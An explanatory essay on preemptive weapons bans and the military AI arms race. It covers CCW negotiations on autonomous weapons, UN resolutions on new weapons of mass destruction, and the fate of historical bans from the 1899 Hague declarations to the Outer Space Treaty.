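# Banning weapons in advance and the AI arms race

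## What is a preemptive weapons ban, and why does it matter for AI?

A preemptive weapons ban is a legal prohibition that states agree on before anyone has used a weapon or armies have deployed it widely. Most weapons treaties came later. States outlawed anti-personnel landmines in 1997, for example, after those mines had maimed civilians for decades. The usual examples of a preemptive ban are the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states renounced certain exploding bullets, and a 1995 protocol against lasers that permanently blind people. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols, adopted the laser ban. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation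 that promotes the law of war, counts both bans among the most effective disarmament efforts.

Interest in such bans has revived because states are competing to build and field AI for military advantage, each responding to the others' progress. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI describes this arms race as already under way. Each state may be arming mainly because it cannot trust the rest to hold back. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and an early ban looks like a way out of it. The argument for a ban is roughly that the international community already agrees that states should ban some weapons before anyone uses them, and that this agreement should guide states in an AI arms race.

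The argument combines three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. One claim is that states may legitimately ban a weapon based on a forecast, before it has hurt anyone. The bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 are direct evidence for this. Another claim is that extreme potential harm is enough by itself to justify a ban. The two bans are much weaker evidence here, because an exploding bullet wounds one soldier at a time and a blinding laser does not kill. States gave up these weapons because they were cruel. Support for banning a weapon because of the scale of its potential harm has to come from other sources, mainly UN texts on new weapons of mass destruction.

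The remaining claim is that military AI is among the weapons that should be banned in advance. A government can accept the earlier claims and still reject this one. In September 2026, Russia's delegate told other CCW parties that his government saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

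### What a ban covers, and when it comes

A state can promise not to use a weapon, not to possess it, or not to develop it. The full title of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 mentions "development, production and stockpiling" but not use, because states had already renounced the use of such weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The full title of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists use as well as the other three.

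If states ban only the use of a weapon, each may keep its arsenal and laboratories, so the promise is easy to make and quick to break. A ban on possession requires governments to destroy the weapons they have. A ban on development extends to research, where outsiders have the most trouble telling a forbidden project from a permitted one.

The current draft rules on autonomous weapons mix these levels. They come from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a body open to all parties that has discussed the subject since 2017. The December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of any such weapon that nobody could use lawfully. States would also "refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring these weapons, though they could keep a minimum quantity for training and for work on countermeasures.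 The draft is softer on development, requiring states to take the prohibitions into account when they design a weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went further, proposing a rule against both developing and using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger.

The timing of a ban matters as much as its scope. If states ban a weapon before anyone invents it, no army loses anything, but negotiators must describe something nobody has built. If they ban it after development begins but before deployment, there are already prototypes and budgets that officials want to protect. If they ban it after deployment but before first use, armies may already have large stocks and must give up weapons they have paid for.

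The ICRC says its two favoured precedents succeeded because no one had fielded the weapons, which made full compliance possible. It contrasts them with landmines, which some military powers will not renounce before their potential adversaries do. This is plausible, but two cases cannot rule out the simpler explanation that armies had little need for either weapon.

It is partly too late for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wrote in June 2026 that they are "already a reality", in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported deployments in Ukraine in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, was more guarded. Activists told the AP that drones able to strike on their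 own had appeared in some conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. A ban adopted now could therefore be preemptive only by coming before wide deployment or by covering kinds of autonomous weapon that armies do not yet use.

### Two meanings of consensus

Consensus on a ban usually means that most people who matter agree. In diplomacy, consensus is also a procedure in which a decision passes only if no state objects.

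The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. Suppose that 127 of its 128 parties favoured a protocol against some new weapon and one objected. The protocol would fail, even if the objector persuaded no other state, and however many people the other 127 governments represented. In the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, states decide by majority vote, so a proposal with the same support would pass with more than 99 per cent of the vote.

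The procedure can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a state may let a text pass without agreeing with much of it. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey nevertheless put on record that the report's references to human control and judgement set no new legal standards, and that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one. Whether a proposal passes or fails is therefore weak evidence of whether states share a conviction.

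The CCW has to decide by consensus to keep the major military powers involved. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", and it consists of a general framework and separate protocols, including ones on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Many governments thought the restrictions were still too weak, so in 1997 they wrote a treaty outside the CCW that banned anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it. The CCW's parties have so far kept to consensus on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to two more years of talks, without committing to binding rules.

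### What each kind of text obliges a state to do

The Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that conventions on specific weapons bind only the states that join them, so a government that stays out may lawfully keep weapons that the others have given up. The exception is customary law, which consists of rules that bind all states because states follow them consistently and believe the law requires them to. The ICRC considers the ban on using blinding lasers to be customary law.

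General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not legally binding. In 2023 and 2024 the Assembly affirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but a state can vote for such a resolution and continue its weapons programme without breaching it. The vote does show how many governments are willing to take a public position, which can help start negotiations.

Political declarations are promises or statements of view that do not legally bind the governments that make them. In October 2022, seventy states issued a joint statement in the First Committee on the need for humans to exert appropriate control over weapons. A government that ignored the statement after signing it would face only embarrassment. Some documents called declarations are legally binding, however, such as the St Petersburg Declaration, which is a treaty. Negotiators sometimes deliberately leave open whether a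 document will be binding. The experts' mandate was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature, which allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft.

### The law that already applies

Any new ban would add to international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. Its central rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A warship is a military objective by its nature. A civilian bus can become one while it carries soldiers and stop being one when it returns to civilian use, so a correct judgement about its status may be out of date an hour later.

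The same principle makes a weapon unlawful everywhere if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this prohibition already covers any autonomous weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, because launching one amounts to firing blind.

The law also protects soldiers. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning more than a military purpose can justify. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches the law of war, considers this rule's meaning unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to set objective criteria. The principle behind the rule dates back at least to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers applied it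 again.

The Martens clause is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no treaty applies, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It appeals to opponents of a new weapon because it applies even before a treaty covers that weapon. But states have never agreed on how to determine what the public conscience dictates, or whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon. The experts copied it into their draft without saying what it means for autonomous weapons.

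Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the closest thing in existing law to a preventive check. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the protocol or any other international law binding on that state would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The vast majority of states have joined the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. The United States has not, but the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

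Governments that see no need for new rules can point to these reviews, which come early enough to stop a weapon. But each state reviews its own weapons using its own reading of the law. The ICRC notes in its guide to such reviews that Article 36 does not prescribe a method, and according to an undated ICRC page, *Review of new weapons*, "only a few" countries were known to have a formal procedure. Software makes reviews harder, because if a weapon keeps learning after approval and its choice of targets changes, the state has to review it again. The ICRC concludes that reviews are essential but cannot replace common limits, because governments disagree about what the existing rules require.

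### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC and the Pentagon both define it in nearly those words. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals and compare them with a stored "target profile". The weapon strikes when they match. The user knows what kind of target it will hit but usually cannot know which one, or exactly when and where.

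A warship's close-in defence gun clearly qualifies as an autonomous weapon when it runs in automatic mode. It detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could give the order. A sailor can watch and interrupt it, but the Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or follow a target that a human has already chosen. For example, it excludes a drone that flies itself to an area, where a distant operator picks out one vehicle on a screen and fires a missile that stays locked on it.

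The disputed cases lie between these. One example is a homing missile that a crew fires towards a column of tanks beyond the horizon and that starts searching for a target only when it arrives. The Department of Defense classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew chose that particular column and used procedures that maximize the chance that the missile will find nothing else in view. Choosing only a general type of target, such as a model of tank, would not be enough. A critic could answer that the missile's sensor determines what it hits, and that another vehicle may have driven into view since the launch. The GGE on LAWS moved some way towards this position. Under its draft, a weapon may still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

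Delegations have argued at length over single words in the definition. The experts' draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Some delegations feared that "identify" would narrow the category, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others objected to "lethal" because the law of war does not sort weapons by whether they kill. The draft of December 2025 keeps "lethal" but also covers weapons that only injure people or destroy objects.

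This definition is broad enough to include equipment that navies have relied on for years, and the ICRC does not ask states to ban everything it covers. The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The definition also does not depend on AI. A landmine has no computer inside, but it is a crude autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. The definition excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, however advanced its AI, as well as AI for cyber operations, logistics and intelligence analysis. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not affect most of the military competition in AI.

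## Have states agreed that new weapons of extreme harm should be banned in advance?

Nearly every government has at some point endorsed the idea that new weapons of mass destruction should not be created, but no treaty bans such weapons in general. Their agreement consists of a 1948 definition, a 1975 resolution, a long 1978 declaration and a resolution that Belarus now brings to the UN General Assembly every three years. These texts are the main support for the claim that extreme potential harm alone justifies a ban.

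### The 1948 definition

In 1946 the General Assembly set itself the goal of eliminating atomic bombs and "all other major weapons adaptable now or in the future to mass destruction". The Security Council later created a Commission for Conventional Armaments to deal with the remaining weapons. To set the limits of its work, the commission had to decide which weapons counted as weapons of mass destruction.

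Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed defining weapons of extreme harm by how much damage they could do, regardless of how they worked. TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* quotes his definition, which covered any invention that could do as much damage as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

The commission preferred to start from known weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes its definition, which lists atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers "any weapons developed in the future" with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect" to those of an atomic bomb or another listed weapon. The commission did not set a minimum number of deaths or explain what counts as a single weapon.

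The definition prohibited nothing. It was written to separate the work of two UN bodies, and governments later borrowed its wording for disarmament. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1977), the definition shows that the international community had long been aware that military research might produce new devices as destructive as nuclear weapons. That is a fair reading, but being aware of the danger did not mean that states had agreed to ban such weapons.

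### The Soviet draft treaty of 1975

The Soviet Union proposed the first detailed plan for a general ban. In September 1975 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN General Assembly to discuss outlawing the development and manufacture of new weapons of mass destruction. In his letter, circulated as the General Assembly's *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975), he argued that science could already produce weapons "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons", though he named none, and that no international agreement yet dealt with them.

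Gromyko attached a draft treaty whose parties would promise not to develop or manufacture new types of weapons of mass destruction, or to help anyone else do so. The draft left out the list of forbidden weapons, with a note in brackets that it was "to be specified through negotiations on the subject". If a new area of weapons development emerged later, the parties would negotiate about extending the ban to it. A government that suspected another of cheating would first consult that government, and could then take its evidence to the Security Council, which might investigate. The treaty would not restrict peaceful research. Any party could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

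The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution in favour of a treaty banning new weapons of extreme harm in advance on 5 December 1975, by 99 votes to 1 with 15 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it six days later as resolution 3479 (XXX). States said in the resolution that a treaty was necessary and asked the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, then the main negotiating body in Geneva, to write one with help from government experts.

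The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1975) lists only Albania as voting against the Soviet proposal to ban future superweapons. The United States abstained, as did all nine members of the European Community, including Britain, France and West Germany. The West was split, however, as Canada, Norway, Turkey, Japan and Australia voted in favour. China does not appear in the record of the vote. The Soviet Union was therefore the only permanent member of the Security Council to support the proposal, and a ban could hardly work without the other four.

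### One general ban, or one weapon at a time?

Western governments objected that nobody could define or verify a ban on unknown weapons. They wanted states to ban each new weapon once someone had identified it.

Defining the banned weapons is a practical problem, because a government that signs a ban has to be able to tell its scientists what to stop doing. Suppose a physics laboratory in 1976 was working on powerful particle beams, which might eventually treat tumours, become a weapon or lead nowhere. Under a general ban, the government would have to decide whether the laboratory was developing a weapon of mass destruction before anyone knew whether the beam could kill on that scale. Two governments acting in good faith might reach opposite conclusions about identical research.

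Verification is harder still. Inspectors can check for chemical weapons by looking for particular substances and production equipment, but they would not know what to look for with an unknown weapon. The Soviet draft contained no routine inspections and relied on complaints to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union and the United States could each have blocked an inquiry into their own laboratories.

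The core of the Soviet reply, in Gromyko's letter, was that the danger was becoming more real while no agreement covered it. There is a good argument for this view, since by the time outsiders can identify a new weapon, officials probably have a programme to defend. The draft also partly addressed the problem of definition, because negotiators would have agreed on a list and could have added to it.

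But that concession undermined the proposal. Parties only had to negotiate about weapons the treaty did not yet cover, so in practice the ban would have covered only the weapons on its list. An amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it, and could not have taken effect without the consent of the governments chosen to hold the treaty documents. A state with a promising new weapon could have joined the treaty, refused the amendment and kept developing the weapon. The Soviet draft would have worked much like the Western approach, except that it also required parties to keep negotiating.

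The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already contained a more convincing answer to the Western objection. It covers any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, including pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. Its negotiators could write an open-ended ban because biological weapons are a recognisable family, whereas new weapons of mass destruction have nothing in common except the amount of harm they might do. The objection is therefore strong against a general treaty but considerably weaker against a ban on a class of weapon that negotiators can describe, even if some weapons in that class don't exist yet.

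### The compromise of 1978

States came closest to a shared position at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The Assembly adopted the session's Final Document, resolution S-10/2, without a vote on 30 June 1978. A committee of the session had agreed on the draft by consensus early that morning, according to the Assembly's plenary record.

Paragraph 77 of the UN General Assembly's *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* calls on states to take effective measures to stop new kinds of weapons of mass destruction from emerging out of scientific advances. It adds that efforts to prohibit such weapons "should be appropriately pursued", which preserves the Soviet aim in a milder form. The next sentence reflects the Western position by saying that states "could" conclude specific agreements on particular new weapons "which may be identified".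 The paragraph ends by calling for the question to be kept under continuing review.

The neighbouring paragraphs are firmer. Paragraph 76, a single sentence, calls for a convention against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Paragraph 75 describes a complete ban on chemical weapons as one of the most urgent measures of disarmament. For weapons that nobody had identified, states agreed on prevention as a goal but left open whether they would ever write a treaty. Paragraph 31 also requires disarmament agreements to include verification "satisfactory to all parties concerned", a standard that any government with doubts about a general ban could invoke.

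The drafters considered a broader commitment, with one proposed alternative, in a UN General Assembly conference paper from the session, calling on states with large militaries to stop developing "new types of conventional armaments of great destructive capability". That wording would have covered very destructive weapons that didn't count as weapons of mass destruction. The list of negotiating priorities that states adopted has no such clause, so the general commitment to prevention applies only to weapons that meet the 1948 threshold for weapons of mass destruction.

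No general treaty followed. The negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, so the governments that had abstained in 1975 could block a draft. Supporters of a treaty also had no concrete threat to point to, which probably mattered as much as the consensus rule. No new weapon appeared that governments generally agreed belonged in the 1948 category.

The Western approach also has a poor record. The 1948 list named radiological weapons, and in 1978 every government at the special session accepted that states should conclude a convention against them. They still have not done so. Identifying the weapon in advance made it possible to write a treaty, but did not give governments enough reason to finish one. Governments did conclude a treaty on chemical weapons in 1993, long after armies had used them.

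### The resolution that keeps coming back

The idea survives in a Belarus-sponsored resolution on new types and systems of weapons of mass destruction. In it, states reaffirm that they should take effective measures to prevent such weapons from emerging, partly through the Conference on Disarmament, the present negotiating body in Geneva. Thirty-five states co-sponsored the 2020 version, according to *Первый комитет 75-й сессии Генассамблеи ООН принял резолюцию о запрете разработки*, a report on sb.by, the website of a Belarusian state newspaper.

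In 2023 the First Committee approved the text by 174 votes to 3 and the full Assembly by 180 to 3, with one abstention each time, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023). The list does not name the three opponents, but it records an explanation of vote only from the United States.

The First Committee voted again in the autumn of 2026, with 177 states in favour, according to *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026), a report of 3 November by the Belarusian state news agency БЕЛТА. The report says twenty states sponsored the text, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Belarus's foreign ministry took the vote as a sign of demand for the initiative, and the sponsors' wide geographical spread as proof that it was universal. The number of votes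 is better evidence of universal support than the list of sponsors, which was fifteen shorter than in 2020, and the agency mentions no sponsors from Western Europe or North America.

Support on this scale is unusual, but it is less impressive compared with votes on particular weapons. The table compares First Committee votes, including two others from 2023.

| Subject of the resolution | Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
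|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty against new weapons of mass destruction | 1975 | 99 | 1 | 15 |
| New types of weapons of mass destruction | 2023 | 174 | 3 | 1 |
| Use of radiological weapons | 2023 | 159 | 5 | 13 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |

In 2023, four states declined to support the general principle of preventing new weapons. Eighteen declined to support the resolution on radiological weapons, and thirteen declined to support the one on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Belarus voted against the autonomous weapons resolution, although Belarus was the chief sponsor of the general principle in the same session. Russia also voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

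The obvious explanation is that a principle about unnamed weapons doesn't require a government to give anything up, whereas a resolution about a named weapon may affect a programme it is funding. Governments can also have other reasons for how they vote. Russia's delegate complained that the resolution on autonomous weapons would undermine the CCW's expert group, and governments sometimes vote for or against a text because of who wrote it. Still, the gap had not closed by 2026, when the resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

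The repeated votes do not create a legal duty, and it would be hard to argue that they have created customary law. The resolutions may be some evidence of what governments believe the law requires, but custom also depends on what states do, and there is almost no behaviour to examine. A state that has not built an unidentified weapon may have held back on principle or may not have thought of it.

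The record shows a widely shared view that states may act against a weapon because of the harm it could do, before it has harmed anyone. Even the Western governments that disliked the Soviet treaty accepted this in 1978. A supporter of a ban on an AI weapon can fairly cite that view, but to rely on it fully, they have to show that the weapon would cause mass destruction.

### Could an AI weapon be a weapon of mass destruction?

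The 1948 definition does not require a future weapon to use any particular technology, so it would cover a weapon that runs on AI if that weapon had characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the weapons it lists.

*weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, an entry on a website about the history of words, cites a 1985 master's thesis on the Outer Space Treaty that read the term broadly. The thesis argued that the concept is "not a static one" and that a weapon's effect and destructiveness should determine whether it qualifies. The thesis has no legal authority, but its reading follows the wording of the definition closely.

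Large swarms of armed drones are the best candidate. If an attacker released 100,000 small drones over a city, each with an explosive charge and software to find and strike one person, and half of them succeeded, 50,000 people would die. That is within the range of common estimates of deaths from the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. People have killed this many with small weapons before, but they needed thousands of others willing to take part. With autonomous drones, a few people could launch the attack, and doubling the number of drones would roughly double the deaths without requiring more soldiers.

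The threshold may also be lower than the destruction at Nagasaki, because the definition allows comparison with any weapon on the list. A chemical attack that kills a few thousand people is still an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and a much smaller swarm could kill that many.

On the narrow reading, a high death toll is not enough to make something a weapon of mass destruction. In March 1945, American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in one night by dropping incendiaries on Tokyo. The members of the commission must have known about the raid when they wrote their definition three years later, yet they left incendiary bombs off the list. They seem to have been interested in what a weapon does by its nature, not in how many people an air force can kill by using many of them. Individually, the drones in the example are closer to hand grenades than to atomic bombs. If 100,000 of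 them together count as a weapon of mass destruction, it is unclear why 100,000 artillery shells do not.

Supporters of the broad reading can answer that the Tokyo raid took hundreds of aircraft and thousands of airmen, while a swarm that a few people launch with one command behaves like a single weapon. The broad reading therefore depends largely on whether the weapon is the drone or the swarm, which the commission left open. The phrase "new systems of such weapons" in the later resolutions does not settle the question, because "such weapons" are weapons of mass destruction, and the phrase therefore covers new systems made up of weapons that already qualify.

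Paragraph 77 of the 1978 document is also hard to apply to drones, because it concerns weapons based on new scientific principles and achievements. A drone's motor and explosive are old technology. Its software might count as a new achievement, but governments in 1978 were presumably thinking of discoveries in physics or biology.

Diplomatic practice favours the narrow reading. States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in the CCW, which deals with conventional weapons, and in 2023 the First Committee also dealt with them under the heading of conventional weapons. This practice is not a legal ruling, and governments choose forums for many reasons. Still, anyone who wants to move drone swarms into the other category has to change a practice that is more than a decade old.

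For most autonomous weapons, the narrow reading is clearly correct. A warship's defensive gun or a single drone that hunts for radars falls far below the 1948 threshold, whatever software it uses. The broad reading is plausible only for very large swarms that target people, and would be much more persuasive if someone showed that such a swarm could work against a defended city. AI that helps someone make a pathogen is a different case, because the pathogen is already covered as a biological weapon and the software is a tool for producing it.

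Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not make them illegal, since paragraph 77 says only that states "could" conclude an agreement on a weapon they have identified. But it would put political pressure on China and Russia, which sponsored the 2026 resolution on preventing new weapons of mass destruction and would have to explain why they did not want to prevent swarms.

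## Which weapons were banned in advance, and did the bans hold?

Supporters of early bans can cite six agreements besides those on exploding bullets and blinding lasers. Two are declarations from the 1899 Hague peace conference, on bombs dropped from balloons and on gas shells. The other four are Cold War treaties on nuclear weapons in orbit, nuclear weapons on the seabed, biological weapons and hostile changes to the environment.

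Only the bans on gas shells, orbital weapons and seabed weapons were strictly preemptive. The gas ban collapsed in the First World War, while the seabed ban has held. Nobody has confirmed a violation of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but Western intelligence services reportedly believe that Russia is preparing to violate it.

The remaining bans came after the weapons had been used. Austria had sent balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make it rain.

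| Weapon | Date of ban | Maturity at the time | Military value at the time | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | 1899 | Rare, crude use | Unknown | None | Expired in 1905; few major powers renewed it |
| Gas shells | 1899 | No working shell | Unknown | None | Collapsed in 1914–15 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | Bombs and rockets existed; none in orbit | Low | Tracking from the ground | No confirmed breach; US allegations against Russia |
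| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 1971 | Ideas only | Low | Parties' own observation | No known breach |
| Biological weapons | 1972 | Several states had large programmes | Disputed | Complaints to the Security Council | Secret Soviet violation for about 20 years |
| Environmental modification | 1977 | The US had seeded clouds | Doubtful | Complaints to the Security Council | No proven breach |

### Bombs from balloons

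Russia put launching projectiles from balloons on the agenda of the 1899 conference when there was much speculation about future aircraft, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Four years before the aeroplane was invented, states agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1)*), so the ban would have covered aeroplanes too.

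The ban lasted only five years, expiring on 4 September 1905 according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for a time limit because better aircraft might one day hit targets accurately and shorten wars. France, Austria-Hungary and China were among the parties, but Britain did not join.

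States renewed the ban in 1907, this time to last until the end of a third peace conference, according to the text in Martinus Nijhoff's *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives* (1915). Britain now joined, as did the United States, but Germany, France and Russia did not. The third conference never met, so lagen.nu's entry on the 1907 declaration still lists the ban as in force.

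In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of past attempts to restrict weapons, describes this as happening despite the Hague prohibitions, but the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons had expired nine years earlier, and Germany had never joined the renewal. The ban is therefore better evidence that governments abandon bans as a technology improves than that they break them.

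A separate 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns did not hold either. Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain during the First World War, killing about 1,400 people.

### Gas in the First World War

No army had a working gas shell in 1899, when states voted on whether to ban such weapons. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that states were voting without knowing the facts, and he doubted that choking a soldier was crueller than drowning a ship's crew with a torpedo. The United States refused to join the ban. Germany, France and Russia accepted it, and Britain followed in 1907.

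The declaration drew on much older rules against poison, but it was narrow. According to the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, it covered only "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It therefore did not cover shells that also carried shrapnel, which had another object, or gas cylinders, which were not projectiles. The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting.

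France used tear gas grenades within weeks of the start of the war, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, without effect. On 31 January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions at Bolimów, but the gas liquefied in the cold.

The first large, successful gas attack came at Ypres on 22 April 1915. German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Scharre and Lamberth write that the cloud injured or killed 6,000 French troops and that many others fled. Germany failed to exploit the gap in the line, partly because its own soldiers hesitated to advance into the gas.

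Britain and France protested that the attack was illegal. Germany replied that the declaration banned only gas from projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth accept that this was technically correct, but they consider the attack a clear violation of the spirit of the ban and point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Germany had a partial defense there too, because the shells it fired at Neuve-Chapelle also contained shrapnel.

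A few months later Britain released chlorine at Loos, and the wind blew it back over British lines. Both sides then began firing gas from artillery and mortars and stopped pretending to comply with the declaration. By the end of the war they had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead. The declaration lapsed under its own terms no later than April 1917, when the United States entered the war, but by then nobody was observing it.

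This escalation came partly from fear. Germany knew that France had experimented with gas grenades, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell. German officers worried about losing a race for a weapon that might end the war. The declaration included no way to check what France was doing, so it could not reduce that fear.

The Hague conference's third declaration banned bullets that expand in the body, and it is the only one of the three that Scharre and Lamberth count as a success. The ban was not preemptive, because British troops had already used such bullets in colonial wars.

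### Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed

By 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear bombs and rockets that could put them into orbit, but neither had stationed a bomb there. Under Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states promise not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or other celestial bodies, or anywhere else in space. More than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

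The Outer Space Treaty allows missiles to fly through space to their targets. It also allows conventional weapons in orbit, and it lets a government build a nuclear-armed satellite as long as it stays on the ground. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union fielded a missile that could send a warhead part of the way around the Earth before bringing it down. The US government decided that the missile did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

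The superpowers gave up little when they agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo. Both countries already had missiles that could reach the other's cities within about half an hour.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, where nobody had put any. Missile submarines could already hide at sea, and they could also move. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined the treaty, and China joined later, but France never has.

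The superpowers argued less over banning nuclear weapons from the seabed than over other military equipment there. The Soviet Union wanted to remove all military equipment and open every installation to inspection. The United States refused because it relied on underwater sensors to detect submarines and did not want Soviet inspectors near them. It argued that a nuclear installation would be too large and elaborate to hide. The two governments settled on a nuclear ban that each party would check through its own observation.

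### The alleged Russian satellite

An orbital nuclear weapon is much more useful now than in 1967, because armies and economies depend on thousands of satellites. Starfish Prime, an American test in 1962, showed that a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites. According to 24 Канал's *Росія розробляє космічну ядерну зброю* (2026), a similar 1.4-megaton explosion today could make low orbits unusable for years.

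In May 2024 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Russia was using Cosmos-2553, a satellite it launched in February 2022, to test components for an anti-satellite weapon that might carry a nuclear device. They said the satellite itself carried no warhead. *Moscova testează componente pentru arme antisatelit, susțin oficiali americani* (2024) reports that Russia described it as a research satellite, and that President Vladimir Putin said Russia was categorically against putting nuclear weapons in space. But a few weeks earlier, Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

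The allegations became more specific in November 2026. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Days later, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. According to accounts summarised in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026), Russia had assembled it several years earlier and was keeping it near Moscow. The newspaper Al Bayan reported that the services had shared their assessments in early November and thought a launch was possible within 60 days.

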